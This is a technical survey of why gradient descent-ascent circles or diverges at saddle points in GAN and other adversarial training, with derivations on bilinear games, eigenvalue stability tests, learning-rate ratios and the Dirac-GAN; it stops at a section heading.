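# Saddle-point instability in adversarial learning and the remedies for GAN-style training

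## Adversarial training as a search for a saddle point

Adversarial learning methods train two neural networks on opposed objectives. The best known is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from real examples, usually images, to produce new ones of the same kind. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent on a single loss, a number that measures error, and training ends near a point where the loss is low. With two opposed objectives, the solution is instead a saddle point, where the loss is at a minimum with respect to one network's parameters and at a maximum with respect to the other's. Ordinary gradient steps can circle this point or move away from it, and training can break down in the process. GAN researchers have worked on this instability since 2014.

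### The two networks and their loss

In that year Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the game as follows. A generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the real data. Both networks train on one loss:

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G),\qquad V(D,G)=\underset{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}{\mathbb{E}}\log D(x)+\underset{z\sim p_z}{\mathbb{E}}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

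Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the real data and $p_z$ for that of the noise. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples probabilities near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples probabilities near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. The generator never receives a real image as input and gets all its information about the data from gradients passed back through the discriminator.

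For any fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Substituting it into the loss gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, which is zero only when the two distributions match. The generator's optimum is therefore a copy of the data distribution, where $D(x)=\tfrac12$ everywhere and $V=-\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum if the discriminator is at its best in every round and $p_g$ itself can move freely in small steps. They conceded that "the proofs do not apply" when training adjusts network weights instead, as it does in practice.

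Their training loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, pass them through the generator, and draw an equal batch of real examples.
2. Move the discriminator's parameters one small step up the gradient of $V$ on these batches.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 $k$ times in all.
4. Draw fresh noise and move the generator's parameters one small step down the gradient of the second term.
5. Start again from step 1.

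Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step ($k=1$), the least computationally demanding choice.

Step 4 usually uses a different loss. Early in training the generator's samples are poor and $D(G(z))$ is close to 0. If $D$ is a logistic function of a raw score $s$, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, so at $D=0.001$ the generator receives only a thousandth of the full signal. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimising $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, whose slope at the same point is $-(1-D)$, or −0.999. This is called the non-saturating loss, and it keeps the same equilibrium. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that with this loss the game is no longer zero-sum, and no single function $V$ describes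 it. Strictly speaking, training most GANs is therefore a search for an equilibrium of two losses. The saddle-point picture is still a fair guide near the solution, because at $D=\tfrac12$ both slopes equal $-\tfrac12$.

### Bowls, saddles and Nash equilibria

The loss in ordinary training has a lower bound, so it can't decrease forever. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods* that an adversarial loss may have no lower bound. If the minimising steps outweigh the maximising ones, the parameters slide off the side of the saddle and the loss decreases towards minus infinity.

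In the game $f(x,y)=x^2-y^2$, one player controls $x$ and tries to lower $f$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. At $(0,0)$ the value is 0. If only the first player moves, to $x=1$, the value rises to 1, and if only the second moves, to $y=1$, it falls to −1, so either move leaves the player who made it worse off. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of settings from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. When the players share one loss with opposite signs, a Nash equilibrium is the same thing as a saddle point. For neural networks, researchers settle for a local version, in which neither player can gain by making a small change to its own setting.

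Gradient descent on both $x$ and $y$ would miss the saddle point, because $f$ keeps falling as $y$ grows. Descent in $x$ and ascent in $y$ converges to it. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies both $x$ and $y$ by 0.8, so ten steps from $(1,1)$ bring them to about 0.11. This works because $f$ curves upward in $x$ and downward in $y$. The bilinear game, with loss $xy$, lacks this curvature, so the same kind of step circles the saddle point.

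For a general loss $L(u,v)$, with $u$ minimising and $v$ maximising, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent computes both steps from the same point:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\nabla_u L(u_k,v_k),\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+\beta\nabla_v L(u_k,v_k)$$

The alternating version replaces $u_k$ with $u_{k+1}$ in the second formula, so the second player's step accounts for the first player's move. The 2014 loop is alternating, with the discriminator moving first. The late-2016 tutorial recommended simultaneous steps, one for each player. In both versions, the players' update directions at each point, $(-\nabla_u L, \nabla_v L)$, form the gradient vector field of the game. When a single loss is minimized, the corresponding vectors all point downhill on one surface, but in a game there may be no such surface, and a step that helps one player can undo the other's progress.

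### The same form in domain adaptation and fair classification

Adversarial training has uses beyond generating images. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data of one kind, such as shop photographs, and must work on unlabelled data of another, such as webcam pictures. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explicitly states the objective as a saddle point of $L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}$. A feature extractor and a label predictor minimise this expression, while a domain classifier, which predicts from the features where an example came from, maximises it. Because the domain loss carries a minus sign, the maximisation makes the domain classifier accurate, and the minimisation removes from the features whatever the domain classifier relies on. A "gradient reversal layer" leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign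 of the gradient on the backward pass, so standard descent software can carry out both at once. Fair classifiers replace the domain with a protected attribute such as gender. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained an encoder against an adversary that predicts the attribute from the encoded data. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the classifier's output and remarked that guaranteed convergence is hard to get in theory and in practice.

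Some recent evidence suggests that the training difficulty carries over too. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares adversarial debiasing with two fairness penalties that need no adversary, using the Adult census data to predict high incomes. Accuracy varied by ±1.26 points with the adversary and by ±0.39 and ±0.51 with the penalties. The gap between men and women in predicted high incomes was 16.3 ± 7.5 points with the adversary, against 1.3 and 2.1 with the penalties. The paper attributes the wider spread in accuracy to harder optimisation, which is plausible, though one dataset cannot establish it.

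### Five different failures

"Instability" is a loose word in this literature. It covers at least five events, and a remedy for one may leave another untouched.

When training oscillates, the parameters keep moving and never settle. The tutorial describes GANs that switch from generating one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium. Training diverges when parameters or gradients grow until the run is useless.

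Vanishing generator gradients look like the opposite problem, because the generator hardly moves although its samples are still bad. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) attributes this to geometry. Real and generated images can lie on thin sheets within the space of all possible images, so that a perfect discriminator exists, and such a discriminator is flat almost everywhere. In an experiment with a fixed generator and a discriminator trained from scratch, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank, "in the best case", by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. The non-saturating loss removes the flat region, but a survey, *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), holds that it contributes to more unstable and oscillating training. *Image Modeling* (2026) still puts vanishing gradients first among the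 practical difficulties of GAN training.

Edwards and Storkey found that an adversary gave weak gradients when it was too competent and uninformative gradients when it was not competent enough. They tried skipping the adversary's updates once its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, which sometimes helped. The tutorial argues against holding the discriminator back, because a GAN works by estimating the ratio of two densities and the estimate is right only when the discriminator is optimal. It argues that a vanishing gradient should instead be fixed with a better loss.

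Training collapse is a breakdown in sample quality from which training does not recover. Several mechanisms can cause it, and it can happen late in training. In 2017 Yadav and colleagues trained DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN of the time, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. At the default learning rate, they saw collapses at the 45th and 57th passes through the data. At five times that rate, all five runs collapsed.

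Mode collapse occurs when the generator leaves out part of the data distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 of a "Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained for too many steps without updating the discriminator maps many noise vectors to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example many pictures of the same dog from different angles. The tutorial explains collapse by the order of minimization and maximization. In $\min_G\max_D$, the generator faces a discriminator that has already adapted to it, and can do no better than match the data. In $\max_D\min_G$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to map every $z$ to the one point that the discriminator rates most real. Gradient steps enforce neither order. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) observes that gradient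 descent cannot separate identical outputs, which makes it hard to recover from collapse. Mode collapse and oscillation can also occur together. On a toy dataset of several clusters, a generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows that stability and variety are separate matters. The experiments used StackedMNIST, a dataset of composite digit images with 1,000 equally common kinds, and a pretrained digit classifier counted how many kinds the generator produced. They varied the loss and a penalty on the discriminator's squared input gradient, taken on real data (R1) or on generated data (R2).

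| Loss | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classic GAN | R1 only | diverged early |
| Relativistic | R1 only | diverged early |
| Classic GAN | R1 and R2 | stable, 693 of 1,000 kinds |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | stable, all 1,000 kinds |

The relativistic loss scores each generated sample relative to a real one. In this experiment, the penalties determined whether training failed, and the loss determined how much of the data the generator covered. The networks were small and the dataset artificial, so the exact counts may not hold for larger networks or real data. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

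### Scoring the samples

A GAN's loss is a poor guide to the quality of its images, since each network's loss depends on how good the other is. Researchers instead rely on two scores computed from the samples, both using Inception, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs.

The inception score, introduced in 2016, is $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)))$, where $p(y|x)$ is a classifier's distribution over labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all generated images, and KL measures how far the two differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. It detects failed training runs reasonably well. In 2017 experiments by Yadav and colleagues, a GAN scored 8.44 on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate and 1.52 at a rate ten times higher, where it collapsed; real images scored 11.51.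 But the formula doesn't use real data, so a generator that produced only one perfect image for each label would get the maximum score.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, followed in 2017 and does compare the samples with real images. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception for both sets, summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

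with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Missing variety raises the distance, which makes FID the more useful of the two for mode collapse, but any difference that leaves mean and covariance alone is invisible to it. Its expected value also shifts with the number of samples, it sometimes disagrees with human judgement, and a single figure cannot show whether blurred images or missing kinds are to blame. Neither score measures whether the parameters have settled. These are nonetheless the scores by which researchers have mostly judged the remedies, of which Yadav and colleagues listed the common ones in 2017 as early stopping, clipping of gradients or weights, and specialised objective functions.

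## Why gradient steps circle a saddle point or run away from it

The bilinear game $\min_x\max_y xy$ is about the smallest in which gradient descent-ascent fails. Its only saddle point is $(0,0)$, where neither player can change the product by moving alone.

A very simple GAN from *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) reduces to this game. Its generator multiplies noise by $\theta$, and its critic multiplies its input by $\varphi$. The loss is the critic's average score on real data minus its average score on generated data, which equals $\varphi$ times the gap between the averages of the real and generated data. Shifting the origin turns this into a product of the two players' parameters. The critic's slope $\varphi$ keeps rising while the generated average is too low, so it is largest when the generated average is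 correct, and the generator overshoots.

### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. With step size $h$, one simultaneous step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{k+1}\\y_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\h&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_k\\y_k\end{pmatrix}$$

Squaring the two new coordinates and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

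$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

So the squared distance from the saddle point grows by the factor $1+h^2$ at every step, from any starting point. With $h=0.1$, a step from $(1,1)$ leads to $(0.9,\,1.1)$, and the squared distance rises from 2 to 2.02. The distance itself grows by about 0.5% per step, so it is 1.6 times as large after 100 steps and 145 times as large after 1,000.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the growth geometrically. The update direction $(-y,x)$ is at right angles to the line from the saddle point to the current point. Following it continuously would trace a circle, but a step of finite length goes straight along the tangent and ends outside the circle. By Pythagoras, a step of length $hr$ taken at distance $r$ ends at squared distance $r^2+h^2r^2$.

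A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. At $h=0.1$ one lap takes 63 steps and widens the orbit by 37%. At $h=0.01$ a lap takes 628 steps and widens it by 3%. Decaying the step size doesn't bring the path inwards either, because every factor $1+h_k^2$ is greater than 1.

### Alternating steps and the frictionless spring

In the alternating version, $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, and the matrix becomes

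$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\h&1-h^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix for alternating updates has determinant 1, so it preserves area, whereas the matrix for simultaneous updates multiplies area by $1+h^2$. Each alternating step also leaves $x^2+y^2-hxy$ unchanged, as substitution confirms. For $h$ below 2, the points with a given value of this expression form an ellipse around the saddle point, and the iterates move around it forever. At $h=0.1$ the ellipse is only 5% longer than it is wide, and a run that starts at $(1,1)$, at distance 1.41 from the saddle point, never gets closer than about 1.35. Above $h=2$ the curve is a hyperbola and the iterates generally diverge.

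Bailey and colleagues proved the corresponding conservation law for the matrix game $x^\top By$. The limit on the step size in that game is 2 divided by the largest singular value of $B$, the greatest factor by which $B$ can stretch a vector. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the same bound and points out that practitioners mostly use alternating steps, although most theory concerns simultaneous ones.

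Taking several ascent steps for each descent step doesn't help. With $k$ steps of $y$ per step of $x$, the game behaves as if the step size were $\sqrt{k}\,h$, and the orbit stays closed until $\sqrt{k}\,h$ exceeds 2. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proved this for the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with one parameter per player, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*

As the step size shrinks towards zero, both versions approach the same pair of differential equations, $\dot x=-y$ and $\dot y=x$, where the dot means rate of change over time. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives $\ddot x=-x$, the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Its solution, $x(t)=r\cos(t+\phi)$, is an oscillation that never dies down. Yadav and colleagues derived the same result for matrix games with unequal learning rates, where the motion splits into independent oscillators,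 each with its own frequency.

The spring analogy also explains why the order of the updates matters. The conserved quantity $x^2+y^2$ corresponds to the spring's energy. Simultaneous steps are equivalent to Euler's method for solving differential equations, which adds a little energy at each step. Bailey and colleagues note that alternating steps are equivalent to the leapfrog method. Physicists use methods of this class for planetary orbits because they keep the energy nearly constant.

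### The eigenvalue test

A general loss $L(u,v)$ can be tested in the same way close to an equilibrium. There the gradient vector field is approximately a matrix times the displacement from the equilibrium. The matrix is the field's Jacobian, which collects its derivatives:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\nabla^2_{uu}L&-\nabla^2_{uv}L\\ \nabla^2_{vu}L&\nabla^2_{vv}L\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal blocks of $J$ describe each player's own curvature, and the off-diagonal blocks describe the interaction between the players. Each eigenvalue $\lambda=a+bi$ of $J$ corresponds to one component of the motion, which in continuous time changes in size as $e^{at}$ and rotates at speed $b$.

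- If every real part $a$ is negative, training that starts close enough converges.
- If any real part is positive, the equilibrium is unstable.
- If all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the linear approximation only rotates. The full system may then converge, diverge or do neither, depending on higher-order terms, and any convergence is generally slow.

In the bilinear game the eigenvalues are $\pm i$. For $x^2-y^2$ they are both $-2$.

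Training takes finite steps, so convergence also depends on the eigenvalues of the update map, the function that turns one set of parameters into the next. For simultaneous steps these eigenvalues are $1+h\lambda$, and training converges locally if they all have modulus below 1. In the bilinear game they are $1\pm ih$, and their modulus $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ is the growth rate found above. For alternating steps in the same game, the eigenvalues have modulus exactly 1 when $h$ is below 2.

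Writing out the condition $|1+h\lambda|<1$ gives a limit on the learning rate. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, state it as

$$h<\frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2}{1+(b/a)^2}\quad\text{for every eigenvalue}$$

In single-loss minimization, $J$ is symmetric, so $b=0$ and the limit is $2/|a|$. In a game, $b$ can be much larger than $a$, and for a given $a$, the permitted learning rate then falls with the square of $b/a$.

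Adding a little curvature to the bilinear game gives the loss $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2$. Gradient flow on this loss has eigenvalues $-\varepsilon\pm i$, so the equilibrium is stable. But with $\varepsilon=0.01$, simultaneous gradient steps converge only if the step size is below about 0.02. Even at the best step size, about 0.01, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold takes about 46,000 steps. Without the interaction term $xy$, a step size of 100 would reach the equilibrium in one step. Since all parameters usually share one learning rate, a single eigenvalue close to the imaginary axis can slow all of training.

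In 2017, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger looked for such eigenvalues in a small GAN. The data were eight tight clusters around a circle, and each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. Under simultaneous steps, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster for 20,000 steps without settling. Near the equilibrium, which they reached with a modified algorithm, most eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis. In a 2018 paper, they attributed this to the data lying close to a lower-dimensional set.

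### When one player overpowers the other

Yadav and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the path slides off the side of the saddle. This can happen in either direction, because maximization steps that are too strong also drive the parameters to extreme values. In their account the cause is an imbalance between the players, whereas the bilinear game fails even when the players are perfectly matched.

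Unequal learning rates alone don't make the path escape the saddle point in the bilinear game. Bailey and colleagues show that, with learning rates $\alpha$ for $x$ and $\beta$ for $y$, the continuous-time path conserves $x^2/\alpha+y^2/\beta$. If one player's learning rate is ten times the other's, the path still goes around the saddle point, but on an ellipse about three times as long as it is wide.

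Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a saddle point is stable in continuous time at every ratio of learning rates if the objective curves strictly upward there for the minimizing player and strictly downward for the maximizing one. Finite steps can still overshoot. For $x^2-y^2$, any step size above 1 moves each player past zero to a point farther away on the opposite side.

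The ratio does matter when one player's own loss curves the wrong way. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

with $x$ minimizing. If $y$ stays at 0, the first player can lower $f$ without limit by moving away from the origin, so the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium. But if $y$ always gives its best response, $y=2.5x$, then $f=5.25x^2$, which has its minimum at $x=0$. Jin and colleagues call such a solution a local minimax point. They argue that it suits GANs better than the Nash equilibrium does, because in a GAN's loss the discriminator responds to a generator already chosen.

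Whether training reaches this point depends on whether $y$ keeps up. If $y$ learns $\tau$ times as fast as $x$, the eigenvalues add up to $2-2\tau$ and multiply to $21\tau$, which gives four cases in continuous time:

| Speed of $y$ relative to $x$ | Path near the origin |
|---|---|
| faster | converges |
| equal | circles |
| slower, down to about 1/23 | spirals outwards |
| below about 1/23 | leaves without circling |

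In the last case, the iterates slide off the saddle because the minimizing player lowers the loss too fast for the maximizing player to raise it back in time. Fiez and Ratliff prove that every strict local minimax point is stable once the ratio of the maximizing player's learning rate to the minimizing player's exceeds some finite threshold. In their four-parameter example, the maximizing player must learn more than twice as fast as the minimizing one.

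Circling better describes the gradient steps when the players interact strongly and have little curvature of their own. The steps slide off the saddle point when one player's loss curves the wrong way and the other responds too slowly, and a similar runaway occurs when the steps are too long. The collapses that Yadav and colleagues observed in 2017 at a higher learning rate don't show which explanation is right. Raising the learning rate for both players leaves their ratio unchanged, which points to steps that were too long. However, neither analysis covers their optimizer, Adam, which rescales every step.

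### Curvature acts as friction

The problem disappears if the loss is strongly convex in $u$ and strongly concave in $v$, which means it curves upward by at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction of $u$ and downward by at least $\mu$ in every direction of $v$. The two interaction blocks in $J$ are transposes of each other with opposite signs, so their effects on the distance to the saddle point cancel and they only rotate the path. The curvature blocks pull the path inwards, like friction on the spring, so every eigenvalue of $J$ has a real part of at most $-\mu$.

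The conclusion also holds far from the equilibrium. Let $\ell$ be the greatest rate at which the gradient vector field can change from point to point. For simultaneous steps, the distance $d_k$ from the equilibrium satisfies

$$d_{k+1}^2\le(1-2h\mu+h^2\ell^2)\,d_k^2$$

The term $h^2\ell^2$ is the outward drift from stepping along the tangent, and $2h\mu$ is the friction. The friction is larger than the drift whenever $h<2\mu/\ell^2$. In the bilinear game $\mu=0$, so no step size satisfies this condition.

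Friction guarantees convergence, but weak friction makes it slow. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) compares the known rates in terms of $\kappa=\ell/\mu$. To reduce the error by a fixed factor, simultaneous steps need on the order of $\kappa^2$ iterations, and alternating steps need at most about $\kappa^{1.5}$. The best possible order for any method that uses only gradients is $\kappa$. With $\kappa=100$, as in the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 10,000, 1,000 and 100 iterations, ignoring constants.

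A smooth loss looks bilinear close to its saddle point only where the players' own curvature vanishes. Yadav and colleagues argue that every smooth, weakly convex loss looks bilinear there, but $x^2-y^2$ keeps its curvature however closely one looks. Neural network losses still aren't strongly convex, because swapping two hidden units gives different parameters with the same loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

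### The last iterate and the average iterate

Even when the parameters circle the saddle point, their average may approach it. The table gives the distance from the saddle point in the game $xy$, as a multiple of the starting distance, for runs from $(1,1)$ with $h=0.1$.

| | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, last iterate | 1.64 | 145 |
| Simultaneous, average iterate | 0.26 | 1.44 |
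| Alternating, last iterate | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Alternating, average iterate | 0.18 | 0.005 |

The average of the simultaneous steps seems to converge at first, but the spiral eventually grows faster than averaging can cancel it. The average of the alternating steps does converge, with an error roughly proportional to $1/(hk)$ after $k$ steps. Gidel and colleagues proved both results. On this game, simultaneous updates cause the outward spiral, although *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics*, lecture notes by Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018), attributes it to alternating updates.

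A general guarantee applies to such averages. A player's regret is how much its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the loss is convex-concave and its slopes are bounded, suitable gradient methods reduce each player's regret at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The sum of the two regrets bounds how much either player could gain by deviating from the averages, so the averages form an approximate equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't apply to the game $xy$ without limits on $x$ and $y$, because simultaneous steps produce ever larger slopes.

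*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster rate for bilinear games in which each player chooses a probability for every available action. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, the average of alternating steps converges at a rate of $1/T$ with a small constant step size. In numerical worst-case calculations for runs of up to 50 steps, simultaneous steps appeared limited to $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes roughly 100 steps at the $1/T$ rate and 10,000 at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

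This guarantee is of little use for neural networks. Its proof replaces the average of many losses with the loss at the average parameters, and that step requires a convex-concave loss. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that a typical GAN's loss isn't convex-concave, and that even if it were, the guarantee wouldn't apply to the final parameters. Shugart and Altschuler call averaged iterates "nonsensical models" in this setting.

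Averaging the weights of good generators can produce a bad one. For example, if a generator $G(z)=abz$ has weights $a$ and $b$, the settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both reproduce $z$ perfectly, but their average, $(0,0)$, outputs zero for every input. Averaging over recent steps, when the weights are still close together, avoids the worst of this problem and has proved useful in practice, but the regret guarantee doesn't explain why.

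### No standard step size rescues the bilinear game

The failures so far involve particular step sizes, which leaves open whether a cleverer schedule would work. Shugart and Altschuler settle this for plain descent-ascent with exact gradients. They let the step sizes $\alpha_k$ for $x$ and $\beta_k$ for $y$ change at every iteration, so that one step on $xy$ multiplies the parameters by

$$U_k=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\alpha_k\\ \beta_k&1\end{pmatrix}$$

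They prove that the method fails to converge if the step sizes meet any one of three conditions.

With non-negative step sizes, the determinant of $U_k$ is $1+\alpha_k\beta_k$, which is at least 1. No sequence of such steps can shrink an area, so the steps cannot bring every starting point to the origin. At most, the points on a single line through the origin converge to it.

With *symmetric step sizes*, where $\alpha_k=\beta_k$ and either sign is allowed, the determinant is $1+\alpha_k^2$ and the distance from the origin never decreases from any starting point.

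With *constant step sizes*, which may have any sign and differ between the two players, the eigenvalues of $U$ are $1\pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$. If $\alpha\beta$ is positive, both have modulus above 1. If it is negative, the eigenvalues are real and one of them exceeds 1. If it is zero, both equal 1. Repeating the same step therefore cannot bring the iterates to zero from every starting point.

The result extends to every bilinear game $x^\top By$ with $B\ne0$. The singular value decomposition of $B$ gives a change of coordinates that splits the game into separate copies of $xy$, each scaled by one singular value. Gradient steps fail on every copy with a non-zero scale, for the same reasons as in the original game $xy$.

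The non-negative case covers most of what practitioners do, including decaying learning rates, separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, and alternating updates, in which one of the two step sizes is zero at each step. If nothing else about the method changes, it can converge on a bilinear game only when the step sizes vary over time, differ between the two players and are sometimes negative. Shugart and Altschuler construct a schedule that meets these conditions and converges.

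## Whether real GANs have a saddle point and settle at it

Nothing slows the circling in the bilinear game because each player's loss is linear in that player's own parameters. A real GAN's loss does curve, so the bilinear result may not carry over. Theoretical results are mixed, and measurements on trained GANs suggest that training often stops at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

### Friction from the discriminator alone

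Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that simultaneous gradient steps can converge near a GAN's equilibrium. They studied losses of the form

$$L(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_z[f(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)))]+\mathbb{E}_x[f(-D_\psi(x))]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\psi$ for the discriminator's. $D$ is here a raw score, which training raises on generated samples and lowers on real ones. (Nagarajan and Kolter use the opposite sign, which changes nothing.) Choosing $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the classic GAN loss. Choosing $f(t)=t$ gives the loss of the Wasserstein GAN, whose critic outputs a score and not a probability. At the equilibrium they consider, the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every real sample a score of 0.

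This game isn't convex-concave, even if both networks are linear, because the loss can curve downwards in the generator's parameters. At the equilibrium that curvature vanishes. A discriminator that outputs 0 everywhere gives every generator the same loss, so the loss is flat in $\theta$, and the Jacobian of the gradient vector field is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-B^\top\\ B&-Q\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=2|f''(0)|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla_\psi D\,\nabla_\psi D^\top]$$

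$B$ is the interaction between the players, and $Q$ is the discriminator's own curvature. All the friction therefore acts on the discriminator.

That is enough. Take an eigenvector of length 1, with a part $a$ for the generator and a part $b$ for the discriminator. The real part of its eigenvalue is $-\bar b^\top Qb$, which is negative unless $b=0$. An eigenvector with $b=0$ would move the generator and leave the discriminator at rest. The theorem's assumption that any change in the generator's distribution alters the discriminator's gradient rules this out. Every oscillation therefore moves the discriminator, where friction damps it.

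The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The generator can reproduce the data exactly. A variant drops this, but needs a discriminator that is linear in its parameters.
- The loss bends at zero, so $f''(0)<0$, and $f'(0)\neq0$.
- Where the loss is flat, moving in the flat direction leads only to equally good equilibria.
- Every generator close to the equilibrium covers exactly the same region as the data.

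One of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples has a single parameter per player. The data and the noise are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator is $G(z)=az$, and the discriminator is $D(x)=wx^2$. At the equilibrium, $a=1$ and $w=0$. The classic loss gives eigenvalues of $-0.05\pm0.33i$, so in continuous time the distance to the equilibrium shrinks to about 39% of its previous value with each rotation. With the Wasserstein loss, $f''(0)=0$, so there is no damping and the eigenvalues are $\pm0.67i$. Their plots show the classic GAN spiralling in to the equilibrium and the Wasserstein GAN orbiting it.

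Their proof assumes an equilibrium exists and holds only close to it. It also covers plain gradient steps, whereas most GANs train with Adam. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) partly fills this gap by proving that Adam, with suitable settings, converges locally near a local Nash equilibrium.

### The Dirac-GAN

The fourth assumption fails when data lie on a thin surface. Mescheder and colleagues used the Dirac-GAN in 2018 to show that convergence can then fail too. Every real sample in it is the number 0. The generator always outputs its one parameter, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$. The general loss becomes

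$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$$

With $f(t)=t$ this is exactly the bilinear game. For any other $f$ the players move according to

$$\dot\theta=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

If $f'$ is never zero, both speeds are zero only at $(0,0)$, so this is the only equilibrium. The Jacobian there has zeros on the diagonal and $-f'(0)$ and $f'(0)$ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are $\pm i f'(0)$.

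Imaginary eigenvalues alone don't rule out slow convergence, but the equations of motion do. When the first is multiplied by $\theta$, the second by $\psi$, and the two are added, the right-hand sides cancel. So $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, and the path is a circle for every choice of $f$. The classic loss, with $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, only halves the speed of rotation near the centre. Simultaneous steps of size $h$ multiply the squared distance from the centre by $1+h^2f'(\psi\theta)^2$, so they spiral outwards, as in the bilinear game.

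The non-saturating loss does somewhat better. It has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium, but Mescheder and colleagues found that it converges in continuous time, though extremely slowly. Based on the higher-order terms, moving from a distance of 1 to 0.1 takes about 63 laps, and moving from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 6,300. Simultaneous steps of finite size $h$ prevent convergence, because their outward drift balances the inward pull at a distance of roughly $\sqrt{2h}$, which is 0.45 for $h=0.1$.

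Researchers still test new methods on the Dirac-GAN first. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), for example, uses the Dirac-GAN's undamped oscillation as the baseline for a new penalty. Huang and colleagues apply the same eigenvalue test to the modern GAN they proposed in 2025.

### Why thin data remove the friction

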